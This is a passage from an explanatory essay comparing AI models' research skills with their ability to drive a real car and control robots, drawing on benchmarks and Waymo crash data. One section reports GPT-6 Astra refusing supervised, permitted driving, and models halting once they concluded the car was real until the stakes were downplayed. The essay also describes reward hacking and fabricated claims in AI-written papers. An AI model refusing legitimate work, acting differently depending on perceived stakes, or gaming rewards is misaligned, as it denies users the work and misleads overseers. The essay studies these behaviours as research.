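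The agents were better at setting up and running a simulation than at showing that the output supported the paper's claim. The ten systems averaged 63 percent for building the model, 62 percent for running it and 43 percent for validating the result. On one task about coupling light into a chip, Astra got full marks for running the simulation and 42 percent for validation. When an agent scored at least 80 percent on both building and running the model, it achieved a full reproduction only 17 percent of the time.

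Scores also varied widely between fields, from an average of 34 percent on radio-frequency filters to 84 percent on computational materials science, a larger gap than the one between the best and worst systems. Some of those tasks may have been harder, but the ranking of systems also changed from field to field. Astra led in six of the twelve areas, and two versions of Claude led in three each. If the best system for simulating antennas isn't always the best one for simulating molecules, we shouldn't expect to learn much about driving from either score.

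Machine-learning papers should suit these agents better, because the whole experiment is code. Salunkhe and colleagues took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and asked four agents to reproduce one central number from each. When the original researchers had released their code, data and trained model, the best agent succeeded on 41 percent of papers. The best rate fell to 27 percent when agents had to train the model themselves, and to 15 percent when they had to write the code. The four models were not among the strongest available, so today's best would probably do better. People fail at this too. One long-running effort to replicate papers without the original code succeeded with 162 out of 255.

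The way the agents failed is more informative than their failure rate. Failed attempts used only 29 percent of their computing budget on average, so most agents stopped well before running out. Their most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper.

Training may explain some of this. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) argues that developers have mostly trained agents on closed, clearly specified problems, whereas anyone replicating a paper has to work out what it leaves unsaid. The researchers trained an extra layer, Faraday, to sit above an existing coding agent and handle that part, so they evidently didn't expect coding skill to be enough. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) describes agents that reproduced social science results without the original code. All of them had difficulty going from individual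 estimates to whole tables and papers.

Somewhat older scores also show a gap between answering questions about science and doing it. According to R&D World's account of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, leading models did better on average than human chemists on a set of chemistry questions, but the best systems scored below 20 percent on replicating astrophysics papers.

### What acceptance measures

Peer reviewers usually read a paper without rerunning its experiments, so a paper can be convincing and still be wrong. In the study by Gaddipati and colleagues, the six systems produced 45 manuscripts, of which 8 were too short to review. The automated process accepted 10 of the remaining 37. Experienced human reviewers then read the 10 accepted papers, mostly recommended rejection, and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 percent of their reviews. The sample is small, the models were old,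 and the reviewers knew that a machine had written every paper, which may have made them stricter.

Good writing used to help somewhat in judging the research behind it, because researchers who wrote carefully had often worked carefully too. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether it still does. They collected about two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and estimated from the wording of the abstracts which ones a language model had helped to write. Longer words and sentences went with a higher chance of publication among preprints without signs of a language model, but with a lower chance among those with such signs. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

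Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written prose often disguises weak research. But they measured quality by whether a paper was published, so they directly observed only how reviewers reacted. Reviewers may have noticed that the research was weak, or recognized a chatbot's style and judged the paper more harshly for it. Either way, complex prose no longer improved a paper's chances of publication. The data end in June 2024, and later models write better.

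In mathematics, by contrast, AI systems often write correct proofs but bad papers. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that an AI-written proof in quantum computing, which comes with a Lean version, explains the routine preparation at length and then introduces the crucial idea deep in the paper as if it were obvious. Melanie Wood, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, found very similar ideas in the literature that an AI-written paper hadn't credited. She said this would be professional malpractice for a human who knew of the earlier work.

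Lean checks the formal statement and not the paper, so the two can differ. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. For the invariant subspace problem, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) ran the Lean proof through three separate checkers and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces.

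An accepted paper mainly shows that a system can write something a few experts find good enough, while a proof checked in Lean shows that it got something right. Driving is closer to proving something in Lean, because a persuasive account of the drive doesn't change how well the system drove.

### Skills that could be useful elsewhere

OpenAI argues that the abilities behind the unit-distance proof, such as keeping a long argument coherent and connecting distant ideas, should also make a model useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. This is a plausible prediction, not a measurement. Much of the work in those fields is also more like mathematics than driving is.

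In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom says that to find the proof, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong, think of moving the construction into more complicated number systems, and know a specialized branch of number theory. The model met all four conditions by combining great patience with very wide technical knowledge. Wide knowledge might help a driver make sense of an odd road sign, but patience doesn't help when the driver has to brake immediately.

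Search carries over to tasks where a model can easily make many attempts and a reliable test can separate the good ones from the bad. A driving simulator largely meets both conditions, so a model could use search there to find a good control program, and its coding skill would help directly. Search is little help when the model is driving a real car, because it can't retry.

The AI Scientist's paper is weak evidence of planning, because people fixed the system's four stages of work in advance. Astra's work on the reproduction tasks is better evidence, because Astra took about 350 steps and six hours per paper and nobody had laid out the stages for it. That kind of planning could help a driver choose a route or decide what to do about a blocked road, where a few seconds' delay may not matter.

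The skill a driver needs most is probably checking for errors, and the research record is least encouraging on that skill. In mathematics, the proof assistant Lean can check the work. In experiments, the agents had to do more of the checking themselves, and validation was their weakest stage. A driver has to notice from moving images that the car is drifting while there is still time to correct it.

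## Tests of general-purpose models at the wheel

Only a driving test can show whether a model detects the car's drift early enough to correct it. In DrivingBench, Ramabadran and colleagues gave each of the four models up to three attempts at the course, with no further training. The test provides the most direct evidence available on whether one system can both write scientific papers and drive.

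### The car and its controls

The Corolla had a comma four, a computer that sits on the windscreen and can operate a car's steering, accelerator and brakes. The model under test made every driving decision, and the comma four carried out its commands using a modified version of openpilot, a self-driving program.

A model could get the latest pictures from two cameras, along with their age and the car's speed and steering angle. It could also stop the car, or order a movement by setting a direction, a steering percentage, a speed of up to 3.5 metres a second and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. Each new order replaced the previous one, and the car braked when an order ran out. Until then it kept moving while the model computed its next order, so a slow model had to either drive using an old picture or keep stopping.

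The researchers reached this design by trial and error. In earlier versions, the model laid out a path and a program followed it. The models were poor at judging distances in metres, and the program kept rejecting their paths. In one test run, the car rolled 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the program rejected a good turn because the car no longer matched the start of the path. The final version trims most impossible commands to what the car can do. It also reports the steering on the same scale as the commands, so a model can compare its commands with the car's actual steering. Nobody ran a controlled comparison of the designs, but a model that failed with the early controls might have managed with the later ones, so a driving score reflects both the model and its controls.

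### How far the models got

The scores are percentages of the course completed:

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 100 | Not needed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 10 | 45 |
| Grok 4.6 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each score is the furthest point the car reached while within 4 metres of the centre line, which is a generous margin. Astra swung 5.4 metres wide on its first attempt before recovering, and a 3-metre margin would have cut that attempt's score from 49 percent to 17.

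On its second attempt, Astra reached the finish zone after 4 minutes and 44 seconds, at about a third of walking pace. A person would need well under a minute. Still, Astra had clearly learned from its first attempt, after which it wrote that it had decided too soon that the car was lined up and then sped up. On the second attempt it never commanded a speed above 0.8 metres a second, and it checked the cameras 33 times instead of 13. This learning took place within one conversation, with no change to the model's weights.

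Eight of the ten failed attempts ended at the first corner. The models could see the cones but misjudged which side of a diagonal line of them the lane was on. Sol treated a cone's colour as a sign of which edge of the lane it marked. It later identified this as its mistake and planned to ignore colour, but ended up in the same place. Grok planned to send each command before the previous one ran out, but never did so on its next attempt.

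The other two failures, Astra's first attempt and Fable's third, came at a right turn about halfway round. Both models had read the scene roughly correctly but committed to a plan too soon. Fable ordered a gentle turn 20 seconds after its last picture, when the car needed a much sharper one.

The car and the instructions contributed to the failures. The car's tightest turn typically had a radius of about 16 metres, which left little room to recover from a late correction. The instructions given to every model also listed the time for a right-angle turn at full steering and 1 metre a second as about a minute, but it took about 25 seconds. After finding that the car turned more than expected, Fable adopted 30 percent steering as its default and used that setting for the turn that ended its last attempt. On Sol's third attempt, the car reached 2.8 metres a second after Sol had commanded 1.

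### What one cone course can show

Astra's second drive shows that a general-purpose model can complete a simple driving task in a real car. Ramabadran and colleagues think it unlikely that any of the models had trained on much driving data, though the companies don't publish enough for anyone to check.

The failures are harder to interpret. Every attempt had to get past the same first corner, so a model that misread it scored about 6 to 11 percent however well it might have handled the rest. Each model had only one conversation, and attempts within a conversation aren't independent, so a second trial might well change the scores. The models also ran in different coding applications (Codex for the two from OpenAI, Claude Code for Fable and Cursor for Grok), which may have affected their speed and behaviour. The course had no other road users, so even Astra's 100 percent doesn't show that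 it could drive across a city.

### When a model refuses to drive

Astra drove best of the four models but almost didn't take part, because it often refused to control the car during development. Sol drove with the same instructions and tools. In one version, the observation tool labelled the car as a physical vehicle, and Astra cited the label when it refused. The researchers then assured it that a licensed driver was ready to brake and that the car had already completed more than ten supervised runs. This made Astra refuse sooner, before it had used any of the tools. In 16 conversations, the researchers told it to act without deliberating, and it didn't drive in any of them.

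Some models started driving when told they were in a simulation, but they stopped once they concluded from the camera pictures that the car was real. Mentioning the stakes less eventually solved the problem. The final tools report little beyond the car's movement, the connection to the car has "sandbox" in its name, and the instructions explain how to work the controls without dwelling on what they control. With this version, every model drove on every attempt.

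Astra isn't consistently cautious, either. In a separate test called RoboHarm, which Ramabadran and colleagues cite, it refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions to a robot arm.

With an earlier set of instructions, Astra would have scored zero, and readers could easily have concluded that it could not drive. A test of this kind has to report its instructions in full, as DrivingBench does, and record refusals separately from failures.

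### Knowing the rules of the road

Applicants for a driving licence take both a written test and a road test, because someone can know the rules and still be unable to handle a car. The written test is easier to give to a language model. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, presented by Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar in 2025, introduces a set of about 26,000 questions based on the official handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC. It also includes questions about road signs and right of way at intersections, using pictures from a driving simulator.

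GPT-4o, a model from 2024, identified about 94 percent of the signs correctly. It scored between 51 and 60 percent on right-of-way questions, depending on the type of intersection and the camera position. A trained person can get everything right. Reading a sign takes one glance, but a right-of-way question requires working out where each car is, where it is going and which rule applies. GPT-4o scored 5 to 9 points higher when it saw the intersection from above than from a driver's position, so the viewpoint accounts for some of its difficulty, but even from above it got about four in ten answers wrong.

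These are open-loop tests, meaning the model's answers don't affect what happens next. A wrong answer about right of way loses one mark, but in traffic the same mistake changes what the other cars do.

### Merging with another car

Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, ran a closed-loop test of one small part of driving. Two simulated cars approach a point where their lanes merge, and no rule sets who goes first. A separate copy of a model controls each car. Each copy receives the speeds and distances as text and returns a plan for speeding up or slowing down over the next four seconds. The simulator carries out the first second of the plan, and then the model makes a new one. The model doesn't steer or receive images, and it has no time limit for planning.

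OpenAI's o3 didn't crash in 110 runs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro crashed in 28, or 25 percent. Pairs of people doing the same task in a driving simulator crashed 2.8 percent of the time.

The model o3, which partly powered The AI Scientist, is a rare example of a model that has both helped to write research papers and driven, though it drove only in a very simplified setting. It was extremely cautious, leaving an average gap of 9.3 metres between the cars, compared with 3.9 metres for people. It also earned its clean record against a copy of itself, and a more aggressive driver might have caused it more trouble.

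Excluding the runs that ended in a crash, Gemini's average gap was 3.8 metres, almost exactly the human figure. That average alone would make Gemini look like a normal driver. Neither model responded to relative speed as people do. For the same projected lead at the merge point, people are less likely to go first when they are in the faster car. Relative speed had no clear effect on o3 and the opposite effect on Gemini.

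Small changes to the instructions affected Gemini's crash rate considerably. It fell to about 15 percent when the researchers removed a request to drive like a human, and rose to 38 percent when they removed the record of recent movements. None of these changes pushed o3's crash rate above 4 percent. Mohammad and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could stand in for human drivers in safety simulations, and concluded that the models aren't ready.

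### Finding the way through Hong Kong

Driving also requires keeping track of where you are. *UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu et al., 2026) tests this with a pedestrian instead of a car. It simulates Hong Kong using the government's three-dimensional maps. A model walks through the simulation one action at a time, using the view ahead and a map, and the simulation pauses while the model selects each action. Human testers completed all 810 tasks within the same 150-step limit as the models.

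The best of the twelve models in the main results correctly answered 94 percent of questions about what was in view. None scored above 58 percent on questions about which direction something lay in, where guessing would have scored 25 percent. The best model reached a nearby, visible destination 81 percent of the time, but no model reached a destination a few blocks away more than 5 percent of the time.

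How well a model answered questions was a poor predictor of how well it walked routes. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the best at recognizing what it saw but completed only 24 percent of the short routes. GPT-5.6 Luna completed the most short routes but was among the weaker models at recognition. Across the twelve models, the correlation between overall question score and success on short routes works out to only about 0.26, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

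The models also adapted poorly. When notified that a road on the route had closed, even the most compliant model respected the closure in only 47 percent of runs. On routes with moving pedestrians, every model had a collision rate of at least 76 percent, which is a nuisance on foot but would be lethal in a car.

The Hong Kong test didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which navigates better than its predecessors. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) reports results from a different test, in which a model follows written directions through a simulated environment. Astra succeeded 76 percent of the time without training for the task, and 81 percent with the highest reasoning setting. The Hong Kong scores therefore probably understate what the best current models can do, but nobody has shown that Astra can manage the long routes.

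### Why the models fail

The failures have at least five possible explanations: slow thinking, weak spatial perception, losing track over time, a lack of driving data, and refusal. Differences among the tests help to separate these explanations.

| Test | Does the world wait for the model? | What the model receives | What it controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-of-way questions | Yes | One picture | Nothing | GPT-4o scored 51 to 60 percent |
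| Merging | Yes | Text | Speed | Crashes in 0 and 25 percent of runs |
| Walking in Hong Kong | Yes | Pictures and a map | Movement | At best 81 percent on short routes, 5 percent on long ones |
| Cone course | No | Pictures | Speed and steering | One of four models finished |

Slow thinking was part of the problem in the Corolla. Grok's second attempt ended after a command based on a picture taken 17 seconds earlier, and the car had moved 7.4 metres in that time. The same problem arises when models control robots. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra took an average of 40 seconds per decision on a walking task, with the simulation paused. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that Astra took roughly nine times as long as specialized systems on several robot benchmarks. Longer thinking can improve decisions,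 as the navigation result suggests, but in a moving car it also means the model acts on an older picture.

Slowness can't be the whole explanation, because models also failed in the two simulations that wait for their decisions. Fable's second attempt also suggests this, since the car was moving for only 15 percent of it. When Fable acted on a picture that was 55 seconds old, the car had travelled only 2.1 metres since the picture was taken, yet it still ended up on the wrong side of the cones. The cleanest test would be to run the same course with the car waiting for each decision, but DrivingBench has no such version.

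Poor spatial perception explains more of the failures. Misreading the cones was the most common error in the car, and in Hong Kong the models were far worse at directions than at recognition. The merging task removes the need for perception by giving exact distances and speeds as text. Gemini still crashed in a quarter of its runs, so better perception alone would not have prevented all the failures.

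Models used to be extremely poor at tracking what happens over time. *Probing Multimodal LLMs as World Models for Driving* (Sreeram, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested them on series of frames from a car's camera. GPT-4o could describe single frames well, but it was right only 48 percent of the time about whether the car was speeding up or slowing down, which is no better than chance. GPT-4V, an older model, classified the car as moving forward in every clip, including those the researchers had reversed.

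The Hong Kong results suggest that a version of the problem persisted. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 81 percent of the short routes and 5 percent of the long ones. If a long route were a string of short ones, each with an independent 81 percent chance of success, it would take about 14 of them to bring the completion rate down to 5 percent, but the long routes covered only a few blocks. More than half of the long walks ended closer to the destination than they began, but models often lost ground they had gained or repeated a move that an obstacle had already blocked. The low completion rate seems to come more from models failing to notice that a plan has stopped working than from chance failures adding up.

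The main evidence that a lack of driving data holds these models back comes from the written test. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with 2 billion weights on their questions, and its average on the picture questions rose from 42 to 87 percent, well above GPT-4o's 75. The model evidently had the capacity to answer but lacked the right examples. However, the training and test pictures came from the same simulator, and the test involved no driving. Astra's improvement in the car shows that even a few minutes of experience can help. To find out how much of the remaining gap is due to missing data, someone would have to train one of these models on driving and test it on the course again.

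Refusal explains none of the final DrivingBench scores, because every model drove. It could explain a zero elsewhere.

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) lets researchers compare what a model knows about driving with how well it drives. It combines questions about recorded scenes with 100 simulated traffic scenarios in which models have to yield, merge and avoid obstacles. If a model answers well but drives badly, it must be failing somewhere between understanding a scene and acting in it.

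### Waymo's cars and what they can't do

Waymo's robotaxis are the reverse case, since they drive well but can't write papers. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, they had covered 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The difference is 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for the robotaxis and about 1,025 for human drivers.

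Waymo produced these figures itself. It estimated the human crash rate from police reports and local mileage, then applied a 32 percent correction to account for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, independently reached a similar result. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the institute found Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind reported to police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates for this second group as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The reduction ranged from 35 percent in San Francisco to 76 percent in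 Phoenix, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human one but the sample was small.

The comparison is with an average driver, who may be drowsy or distracted and may have an old car. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mostly shows the value of expensive sensors and automatic emergency braking. A careful driver in a modern car would be a tougher standard. Waymo also hasn't driven enough miles to measure fatal crashes separately.

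Raw crash counts can make driverless cars look more dangerous than they are. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the company had put many more cars on the road. Of the 186 crashes reported in 2026 by early October, 82 happened while the Waymo was stationary.

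The 82 percent figure covers only city streets. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that one car drove into such a zone on November 5, and that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept operating on California's city streets.

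Handling the car wasn't the difficult part in the freeway failures. A driver who sees patrol cars spread across the lanes has to work out what the officers want, and a general-purpose model may well be better at that than at steering. *AutoAgent0* (2026) divides the work in roughly this way. A trained program drives, and fixed rules check its planned path. If the path fails the check, Claude Opus 5 chooses a manoeuvre, such as reversing or going around an obstacle, and the rules check that as well. In simulations of rare situations, the full system did better than each of three driving programs alone. Part of the gain came from extra detectors for pedestrians and obstacles rather than from Opus 5.

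### When each system does only one job

Psychologists call it a "double dissociation" when one person can do A but not B, and another can do B but not A. For example, some people with brain injuries understand speech but can hardly produce it, while others speak fluently but understand little. Strong research models that drive badly and good robotaxis that can't write are a similar pair. They show that a machine can do one of these jobs without being able to do the other.

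The two halves of the evidence aren't equally strong. Waymo's cars can't write papers because nobody gave them a way to produce text, so we can't infer anything from this about what their networks learned from driving. Astra's failure at driving was partial, since it did finish the course.

Researchers who study brain injuries infer from a double dissociation that the two abilities depend on partly separate mechanisms. They can infer this because the patients' brains were much alike before the injury. The same inference doesn't work for Astra and Waymo's software, which never had a common starting point. Even if the two tasks share a great deal, companies that trained one system for text and another for driving would still produce a double dissociation.

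The pattern is also compatible with transfer between the two skills and with a strong correlation between them. Some people can swim but not cycle, and others the reverse, yet fit people tend to be better at both.

A model that can't steer a car may still be able to write software for one. Ramabadran and colleagues wrote much of their own code with Codex, Claude Code and Cursor, the same three applications that the models then used to drive.

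## Tests on robots, and the indirect route of building the controller

A language model may take half a minute to answer, but a program it has written can react many times a second. Robot tests can show how much this speed helps, because researchers have asked the same models both to move a robot themselves and to write or train the software that moves it. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues published such a comparison of twelve models.

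### One model, four ways to control a robot

The simplest tests were textbook exercises, such as keeping a pendulum upright and controlling a one-legged hopper. The harder ones used simulations of three real robots: the four-legged Unitree Go2, with 12 joints; the humanoid Unitree G1, with 29 joints; and a seven-jointed Panda arm that had to move things around a kitchen. The researchers also tested a physical Go2 in their office.

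Depending on the machine, a model could control it in up to four ways:

- Direct control: the model sets the motor forces, or the arm's next movement, one step at a time.
- Written controller: the model writes a Python program that reads the sensors and sets the motors.
- Trained controller: the model writes a scoring rule, designs a small network and trains it by reinforcement learning. The network then does the controlling.
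- Commands to a ready-made policy: a policy is the network or program that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Someone else has already trained it, and the model gives it orders such as a walking speed and direction.

The models are far too slow to control a legged robot directly in real time. Every model would have failed for that reason alone, and nobody could have told good commands from bad ones. So the researchers stopped the simulated clock while a model worked out its next command. The legged robot scores therefore estimate what the models could do if they were a few hundred times faster. The researchers left the clock running for the arm because it stands on a fixed base and can't fall over.

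The researchers also worried that the models might reproduce solutions from their training data, since the pendulum and the hopper appear all over the internet, in textbooks and shared code. They therefore invented TwinFlipper, a new task based on pinball. The model works the flippers and earns points for the time the ball spends in the air above a certain height. Small, controlled bounces earn much more than the obvious tactic of slamming the ball upwards. All the models did badly at TwinFlipper under direct control. Only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy for it, although it had done relatively poorly with the other methods.

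That pattern recurred throughout the study. The overall score, an average over every robot and task except the navigation tests, ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. But Berman and colleagues found that a model's score on any one test depended as much on the robot and the type of control as on the model. Some models that struggled to control the Go2 through its motor forces still wrote Python controllers that balanced it for nearly two seconds, long enough to show that the balance was stable. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor by any method.

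When the models controlled the arm directly on 40 kitchen tasks, the best succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5 percent) and the worst in none. Every model did much better when it could supervise a vision-language-action model, which is a vision-language model trained further to output a robot's movements. But every pair did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, because the supervisors kept overriding good moves. The strongest supervisors did help on a set of three new tasks that the vision-language-action model always failed by itself.

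The best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks for the Go2 robot when given a ready-made walking policy. In the real office, no model could steer the robot through one lap of the corridors. One model, whose target was a table, kept steering the robot toward the table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

### What "can" and "cannot" leave out

On a set of ten kitchen tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 6 percent of the time when it worked from camera pictures. It succeeded 32 percent of the time when the researchers added a cursor that it could move around the picture to learn what was at a given point and how far away it was. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so a question like "Can Mythos Preview put a plate on a stove?" can't be answered without specifying which tools it has.

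A failure therefore shows only that a model didn't manage a task with one set of controls, not that it can't do the task. A success can overstate the model's own ability, because when a model commands a ready-made policy to walk forward, the policy keeps the robot upright. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks, but it used pretrained whole-body controllers. That result is compatible with the finding that no model could get a humanoid off the floor unaided.

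On the simple machines, most of the newer Claude models did no better than the older ones on the first try, but they did better on later tries because they learned more from their failures.

Performance depends on the model as well as the interface. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave different language models the same controls for a pair of robot arms. The model chose where each hand should go, and ordinary software worked out how to bend the joints. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5 percent of 2,100 attempts, ahead of all 40 specially trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9 percent. Astra's lead was uneven across tasks. It did well when a task required understanding an instruction, but it succeeded only 4 percent of the time on tasks that required precision. On a test of tasks that require memory, *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as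 a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports 92 percent for Astra and 61 percent for the best trained policy on the leaderboard. A claim from July 2026 that language models can't control an arm directly would have been out of date by September.

The best measurements of how much the conditions matter come from *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents chose whether to steer a simulated robot, write a program for it or train a policy. On the same 391 tasks, Astra succeeded 77 percent of the time when it could read the exact state of the simulation and restart without limit, but only 30 percent when it had just the robot's sensors and usually one chance. In a separate series of runs, the success rate rose from 28 percent to 45 percent with the exact position of every object, to 53 percent with unlimited restarts and to 68 percent with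 both. A system driving on a public road would have neither exact positions nor restarts. Success also depended on the coding application, as Astra completed 34 percent of the full set of 456 tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 22 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code.

The agents also changed their approach to suit the conditions. They mostly steered the robot themselves when the simulation paused for them, but when it kept running, they used a program in 97 percent of the attempts the researchers sampled.

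This affects how we should read low scores on driving tests. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 11 simulated driving tasks, including tight parking spaces and a moving gate. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 completed the same two, a courtyard and a hairpin bend, and no model completed any of the other nine. The simulation waited for every decision, so the failures weren't caused by slowness. But the researchers did not let the models hand the steering to a program, which agents nearly always do when time is short. The test therefore measured how well a model steers directly, as the cone course in DrivingBench does.

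### From research skill to a working driver

Some driving systems already divide the work so that the language model's slowness matters less. In *LLM-Driven Scenario-Aware Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model picks a driving mode about once a second, while conventional software controls the car's motion up to 100 times a second. In *REINS* (2026), a language model writes driving rules in advance, and a planner looks them up while the car is driving. The planner calls the model again only when no rule fits.

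People designed both of those systems, but a model that was good enough at research might be able to design one too. It would need driving data, a simulator, a scoring rule, a training run, tests on real roads and a safety case. Research skill helps much more with some of these than with others.

A model can write the code that sorts and labels recordings of people driving, but however well it writes papers, somebody still has to put cars with cameras on the road to make the recordings.

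**Simulator.** A system that runs computer experiments already does the kind of programming needed to build a simulator, and free driving simulators exist. The hard part is knowing whether the simulation matches reality. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three AI agents each wrote software to make a robot push a T-shaped block into place. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed with a real arm, where friction and contact are less predictable.

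In reinforcement learning, the **scoring rule** is called the reward, and language models are quite good at writing it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system called Eureka, in which a language model writes 16 candidate rewards as code. A simulator trains a policy with each, and the model then reads the training statistics and writes a better set.

The danger is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score in a way nobody wanted. For example, if the reward only penalises collisions and leaving the lane, a parked car gets the maximum score. In one study of robots learning to walk and crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than three-quarters of the reference reward, but two human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Agentic Robots* that training statistics can show that a robot reached the goal without showing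 whether it followed the instructions on the way. A later system therefore also analyses videos of the trained robot, which raised its score for following instructions from 0.47 to 0.70, as judged by another language model.

Training the controller is the step closest to what The AI Scientist does, and *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) makes the same comparison. It describes an agent that ran experiments to improve how a four-legged robot walks, and notes that the work involved more engineering and troubleshooting than a pure search for good settings.

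A model can be good at training robots but very poor at operating them. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on both. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came last at operating a kitchen robot, with 2.1 points out of 100, but fourth at training a humanoid to copy movements such as dancing and running, with 68. The two scores measure different things, so the ranks are more informative than the points. The systems were given a working simulation and a standard training method for the training task, but this help alone doesn't explain the 68, because every system received it and the lowest score was 13.

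A handwritten controller sometimes works better than a trained one. On the simple machines, nearly all of the models that Berman and colleagues tested did better with a controller they wrote than with one they trained. Trained controllers did better in robot football, where Wang and colleagues asked agents to control two humanoids joint by joint, using only the robots' sensors. Agents that had a graphics processor, training software and a worked example won 4 of 20 matches, all with trained policies. Without those resources, they wrote the walking movements by hand and lost or drew all 20. Astra won one match 10–8 with a trained policy and lost another 3–13 with a handwritten program.

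The agents in the *ENPIRE* study went on to train real robot arms and reached success rates of 99 percent at jobs such as plugging pins into holes and cutting a zip tie. People had first helped them build a way to reset the scene automatically, a check on whether each attempt had worked, and limits on where the arm could move. The 99 percent figure also allows up to eight tries at the task, while a car has to get through a junction safely on the first try.

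The closest example in driving is *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents to improve the software around an existing driving network without changing the network's weights. The agents read records of simulated drives and revised the code for manoeuvres such as merging or passing an obstacle. On routes reserved for testing, the network alone had a driving score of 25 out of 100, and successive versions of the full system scored 36, 44 and 52. The rise from 25 to 36 includes the benefit of adding a framework that the researchers had designed, so the rise from 36 to 52 better reflects the value of the revisions. That is a large improvement, but a car that scores 52 in a simulator is still far from ready for the road.

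A policy that performs well in one set of conditions may do worse in another. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reports that a trained policy, making 20 decisions a second, drove for hours in a simulator without a collision. The roads were empty, so the test didn't show how the policy would handle traffic or pedestrians. In *RLE-Bench*, agents trained policies for robot arms and could check them against a practice test. When the final test included disturbances that the agents hadn't seen, success rates were 19 points below the practice scores on one set of tasks and 41 points below on another.

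Real driving also takes a long time. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about one injury crash every 264,000 miles. A single car driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take a year to cover that distance. To show that a new system was as safe as a person, a developer would need many such crashes or a very long distance without them. More cars would shorten the wait, and better research might reduce the miles required, but a model can't replace the driving with more reasoning.

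A **safety case** is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A language model could write a persuasive one, but like AI-written papers, it could read well without being right. Most of the evidence has to come from the road tests, and Ma and colleagues warn that success in simulation doesn't establish that a system is reliable or safe in the real world. Somebody also has to decide how safe the car must be and take responsibility if it kills someone.

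So research skill helps most with building the simulator, designing the reward and training the controller, and least with collecting data and proving that the result is safe. Robot experiments suggest that current models could do much of the first three tasks, at least when people help set up the tests. No language model in these studies built a driving controller from scratch and put it on a public road. In Anthropic's June 2026 tests, Claude could do much of the work of programming a robot dog, but Anthropic notes that none of the tasks required developing a low-level control policy.

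### Is building a driver the same as driving?

An obvious objection is that this is tool-building, not transfer. A language model that trains a driving network hasn't learned to drive. If the model drove the Corolla again without the network, it would presumably misread the same cones. The driving skill is in the network's weights and came from the network's own practice.

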